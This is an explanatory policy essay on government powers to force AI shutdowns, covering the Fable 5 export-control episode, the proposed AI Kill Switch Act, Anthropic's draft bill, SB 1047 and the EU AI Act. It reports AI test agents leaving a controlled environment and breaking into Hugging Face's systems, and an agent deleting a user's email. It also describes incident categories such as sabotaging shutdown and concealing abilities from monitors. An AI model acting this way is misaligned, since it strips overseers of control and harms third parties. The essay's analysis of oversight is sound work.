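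On 26 June the government let certain American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after the letter. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often.

A provider can therefore withdraw a hosted model from hundreds of millions of people in an evening. In July, OpenAI took ten days to find and shut down every saved version of its own test models, but Anthropic had an easier job because it only had to end its customers' access. The order didn't require it to stop running the models for its American staff. The government was also worried about what people might do with the model, and wasn't trying to halt a misbehaving agent.

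Anthropic couldn't apply the order to only the users it targeted, because the order distinguished them by something Anthropic didn't record. But a provider knows which account each request comes from, so it could obey an order to suspend one operator's account without affecting others.

### A trade rule used as an off switch

The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which normally govern goods and technology leaving the country. It used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. The rules also cover "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States.

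Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that it is. Fable 5's users send prompts and get answers but never receive the model or its source code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The letter also cited a provision about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, though the letter itself applied to every foreigner. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis more plausible, because some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology. Still, he points out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if they already applied.

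Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June. It argued that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest", as War on the Rocks reported. The government lifted the controls a week later.

Even if the order was lawful, export control is a poor way to stop a misbehaving agent. If an American company's agent were corrupting an American hospital's records, there might be no foreign user and no export to forbid.

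### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would give the government a power designed for the purpose. Under U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company would have to meet three tests to be covered:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing, or a product that includes such a system.
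- It offers the technology to others, for example as a hosted service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The last test doesn't make clear whether "the technology" means one model or all of a company's large models taken together. If it means one model, the Act wouldn't apply to a model released in June 2026 until 2027 at the earliest, because that model earned nothing in 2025. Companies now replace their best models within months, so many would never be covered. The sponsors presumably meant the second, but they should state this in the text. The Secretary of Homeland Security, who would have to update both definitions every year, could fix this.

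Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

1. stop the model from producing outputs
2. end users' access to it
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
4. shut the system down

In June Anthropic used the second of these abilities. The third would be the most useful against a single misbehaving agent. The bill doesn't define shutting down or explain how it differs from stopping the outputs.

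The Secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Lieu (2026) calls the response "graduated by design" in *AI is already too powerful*, his opinion article on the bill. The bill requires the Secretary only to consider these measures, although any emergency order must be proportionate.

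The bill sets no maximum failure rate, time limit for halting the model or schedule of tests, omissions that an engineer from a chemical plant or a rocket range would notice. The Secretary's rules might add these requirements, but the accompanying standards for how to shut a model down would be voluntary. The bill also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose kill switch failed in an emergency could apparently repair it three weeks later and owe nothing. Such an exception may be reasonable for a late form, but it removes much of the incentive to test the switch beforehand.

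### When the Secretary could order a shutdown

The Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a company to act once a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage
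- it conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario"

Only the second requires harm. Loss of control is especially broad, since the bill's examples include an agent that changes its safety restrictions without permission or disobeys instructions in a "high-stakes context". An official could arguably apply it to the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. The main protection against overreaction would then be the requirement that an order be proportionate.

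The power is also narrower than its sponsor suggests. Lieu writes that the Secretary could act against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", but the text requires an incident to have already happened. A newly discovered way past a model's safeguards, such as the one Amazon found in June, wouldn't obviously qualify if no agent had misbehaved.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would verify compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review. This is better than relying on the company's confirmation alone, because a company can overlook one of its own models, as OpenAI did in July.

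The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who gave the order, to reconsider it, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine is almost 15 times the daily model revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its models, but only about 15 percent of that revenue for a company that earns $50 billion. The second company would lose much less money by paying the fine than by switching its models off. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would make defying it riskier than if the only penalty were a fine.

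### Would the Hugging Face intrusion have counted?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the OpenAI and Anthropic episodes, but the bill's text might cover neither.

The bill may not cover the intrusion at Hugging Face, because a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI said the intrusion happened during an internal evaluation, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government could argue that this wasn't red-teaming (deliberately probing a system for flaws), because the bill defines red-teaming as something done in "a controlled environment", which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and the agents were still looking for answers to their test when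 they broke in. Excluding the intrusion seems closer to the bill's wording, though including it fits the bill's purpose better.

Excluding tests makes sense because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it, and they might do this less if every result could trigger a federal report or a shutdown order. The sponsors could still protect this research by excluding only what happens on systems whose owners agreed to the test, which Hugging Face had not. The change would also matter for the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed over the summer, which began in tests too.

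The agents also relied partly on a model that OpenAI hadn't yet released. An unreleased model has no customers or revenue, so the Act doesn't cover it if the coverage tests apply to each model separately.

Even with better wording, the Act wouldn't have helped Hugging Face while the intrusion was under way. The Secretary has to address an order to a company, and nobody knew which company was responsible. The intrusion lasted less than three days, and OpenAI would have had 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it.

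The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before its session ends in early January. Otherwise, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Anthropic's draft, California and the EU

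On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the AI companies could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk. A judge in Washington would decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

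The draft would let the government act on a risk alone, whereas Lieu's bill applies only after an incident. But the draft's threshold for harm is much higher. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage, would fall well below it. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. That is plausible, since in June the government did not have to go to a judge or meet a threshold, although its authority was doubtful. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism.

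California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to build in the ability to promptly shut down every copy they controlled, including models still in training. It would have placed a similar duty on companies that rent out large computing clusters. That second duty would have been useful where a customer runs its own model in somebody else's data centre and the developer can't reach it. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the state's attorney general could have gone to court. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings.

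Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The Act gives this control to the organisation that uses the system, so a victim elsewhere couldn't use it.

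Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can estimate which country a user is in much more easily than it can check nationality, so it could withdraw a model in the EU without withdrawing it everywhere. But a withdrawal that covers only users in the EU might not stop an agent that an operator in Brazil was running against a hospital in Lyon.

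CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU also covers smaller models than the American bills do and can designate individual ones as posing a systemic risk.

| Measure | Who could demand a stop | Grounds | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control order | US Commerce Department | A security concern, with no published threshold | Lifted on 30 June |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | In committee |
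| Anthropic's draft | A judge, at the government's request | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage | Under revision |
| California's SB 1047 | A court, if the attorney general sued | A violation of the law | Vetoed in 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | Their own judgement | Postponed to December 2027 or later |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | A breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk | In force since 2 August |

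### The case for a power to order shutdowns

The argument for giving a government this power has four premises.

1. Some AI agents will do serious harm unless somebody halts them quickly.
2. The companies able to halt them will sometimes fail to do so by themselves.
3. Those companies can halt the agents if a government orders them to.
4. The orders will prevent more harm than they cause.

The first premise is a forecast. The known incidents of 2026 caused limited damage, but the agents involved took control of servers within hours, and most later agents will likely be more capable.

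**Will companies fail to act?** A company has good reasons to stop its own misbehaving agent, including its reputation and the risk of a lawsuit, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that these aren't always enough. On 27 June OpenAI's staff traced an alarm to their own test and let the test continue. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, says that somebody who notices a problem in another company's system could need hours or days to reach and persuade the right people.

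A power to give orders helps when a company refuses or hesitates to act, but not when it doesn't know about the problem. In that case the company needs information, which it could get through an emergency telephone line answered by a competent person. California already requires robotaxi companies to have one. Such a line would cost little and raise few of the objections that follow, so it seems worth having whatever Congress decides about shutdowns.

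A company can't stop a running copy of its model if the operator has downloaded the model or somebody has stolen it. In an interview reproduced in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu acknowledged that the bill doesn't cover open-weight models, because people can change them however they want once a developer releases them. He argued that a law limited to closed models would still be useful because those models are already breaking into other companies' systems.

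Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, draws a stronger conclusion from the same gap, that officials should have to show that open or foreign models can't already do the same thing before they restrict a closed American model. Otherwise, she argues, the restriction brings no security and pushes users towards models that nobody can switch off. This is a good argument against an order like the one in June, which was about what a model could do. It doesn't work against an order to halt an agent that is attacking a hospital, because other models, even if equally capable, aren't carrying out that attack.

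**Would officials use the power wrongly, or for political ends?** The June order gives critics several grounds for suspicion. Anthropic was already in court with the administration over the Pentagon's decision to treat it as a security risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote when the controls ended that officials had been working to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Another company couldn't check itself against that standard. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked whether the government could now switch off an American AI company every time somebody reported a vulnerability.

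Outsiders can't tell whether the order was political, because the government presented its evidence verbally and published no threshold. An honest official who believed that Fable 5 could be turned into a weapon might have given the same order.

Supporters of a statute reply that the government has already shown it will act without one. Lieu writes of June that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". Even Anthropic agrees that a government should be able to block dangerous deployments if the process is fair and based on technical facts. This reply is persuasive, but a statute restrains officials only if its terms are tight. The AI Kill Switch Act defines loss of control very broadly and lets the Secretary ignore an appeal. It also doesn't forbid the Commerce Department from using export controls again, so a company could face both those controls and an order under the Act.

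Maldonado reports that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable, according to British lawmakers. She expects cautious buyers to split their work between providers or keep the best American models out of critical operations. That would be expensive, but it would make a future shutdown safer, just as a driverless fleet is safer with a plan for stopping all its vehicles at once. The bill requires officials to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when they write the rules. The requirement to notify users starts only when the order is issued, so a hospital might first learn of a shutdown when its software fails.

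A careful process may take too long. Maldonado wants companies to get written notice, a chance to respond and time to fix the problem. If that took two days, most of the intrusion at Hugging Face would have been over. Faulty software can also do damage faster than any official could react. *AI Kill Switch* (2026), a guide for businesses, describes how Knight Capital, an American trading firm, installed a bad update in August 2012 that ran for about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $400 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. No government order would have arrived in time, so the firm needed its own automatic stop.

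For slower emergencies, the choice between acting first and checking first depends largely on how much the order would switch off. Suppose that officials need ten hours to check a report about an agent that, if the report is true, does $1 million of damage an hour. Let *p* be the chance that the report is true. On average:

cost of checking first = *p* × $10 million

cost of stopping first = (1 − *p*) × cost of a needless stop

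If needlessly suspending one account costs $50,000, stopping first is better whenever *p* is above about 0.5 percent. If needlessly withdrawing a whole model costs $100 million, *p* has to be above about 91 percent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a law should require very little evidence before a brief suspension of one account and a great deal before a global shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act uses the same trigger for both and relies on the Secretary to respond proportionately.

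### Who should decide

Voters like the idea of a kill switch. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 percent supported requiring companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. Somebody could easily support this requirement without trusting a politician to order a shutdown. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

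A Secretary of Homeland Security can act within minutes but answers to a president who may be in a dispute with the company. A judge is more independent and can sometimes decide within hours, as judges do with police warrants. But few judges could assess a technical claim about a model without help. Independent evaluators could help, but under Anthropic's draft they might depend on the AI companies for their income. The provider knows its own systems best but has the most to lose from switching them off.

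ControlAI also raises the possibility of an international kill switch. Letting many governments use it would make mistaken shutdowns more frequent. If ten governments could each trigger a worldwide shutdown, and each did so wrongly once every 20 years, there would be a needless shutdown about every two years. Requiring several of them to agree would prevent most of these, but would also give each government a chance to protect its own companies.

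Congress could, for example, let an official suspend named accounts for up to 48 hours on a credible report, but require a judge's approval for anything longer or broader, except where lives were in immediate danger. An order that expired automatically would also protect companies if an official was slow to admit a mistake. In June Anthropic got its models back through private negotiation, with no published standard for what would satisfy the government. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one, so a shutdown would last until the Secretary or a court ended it.
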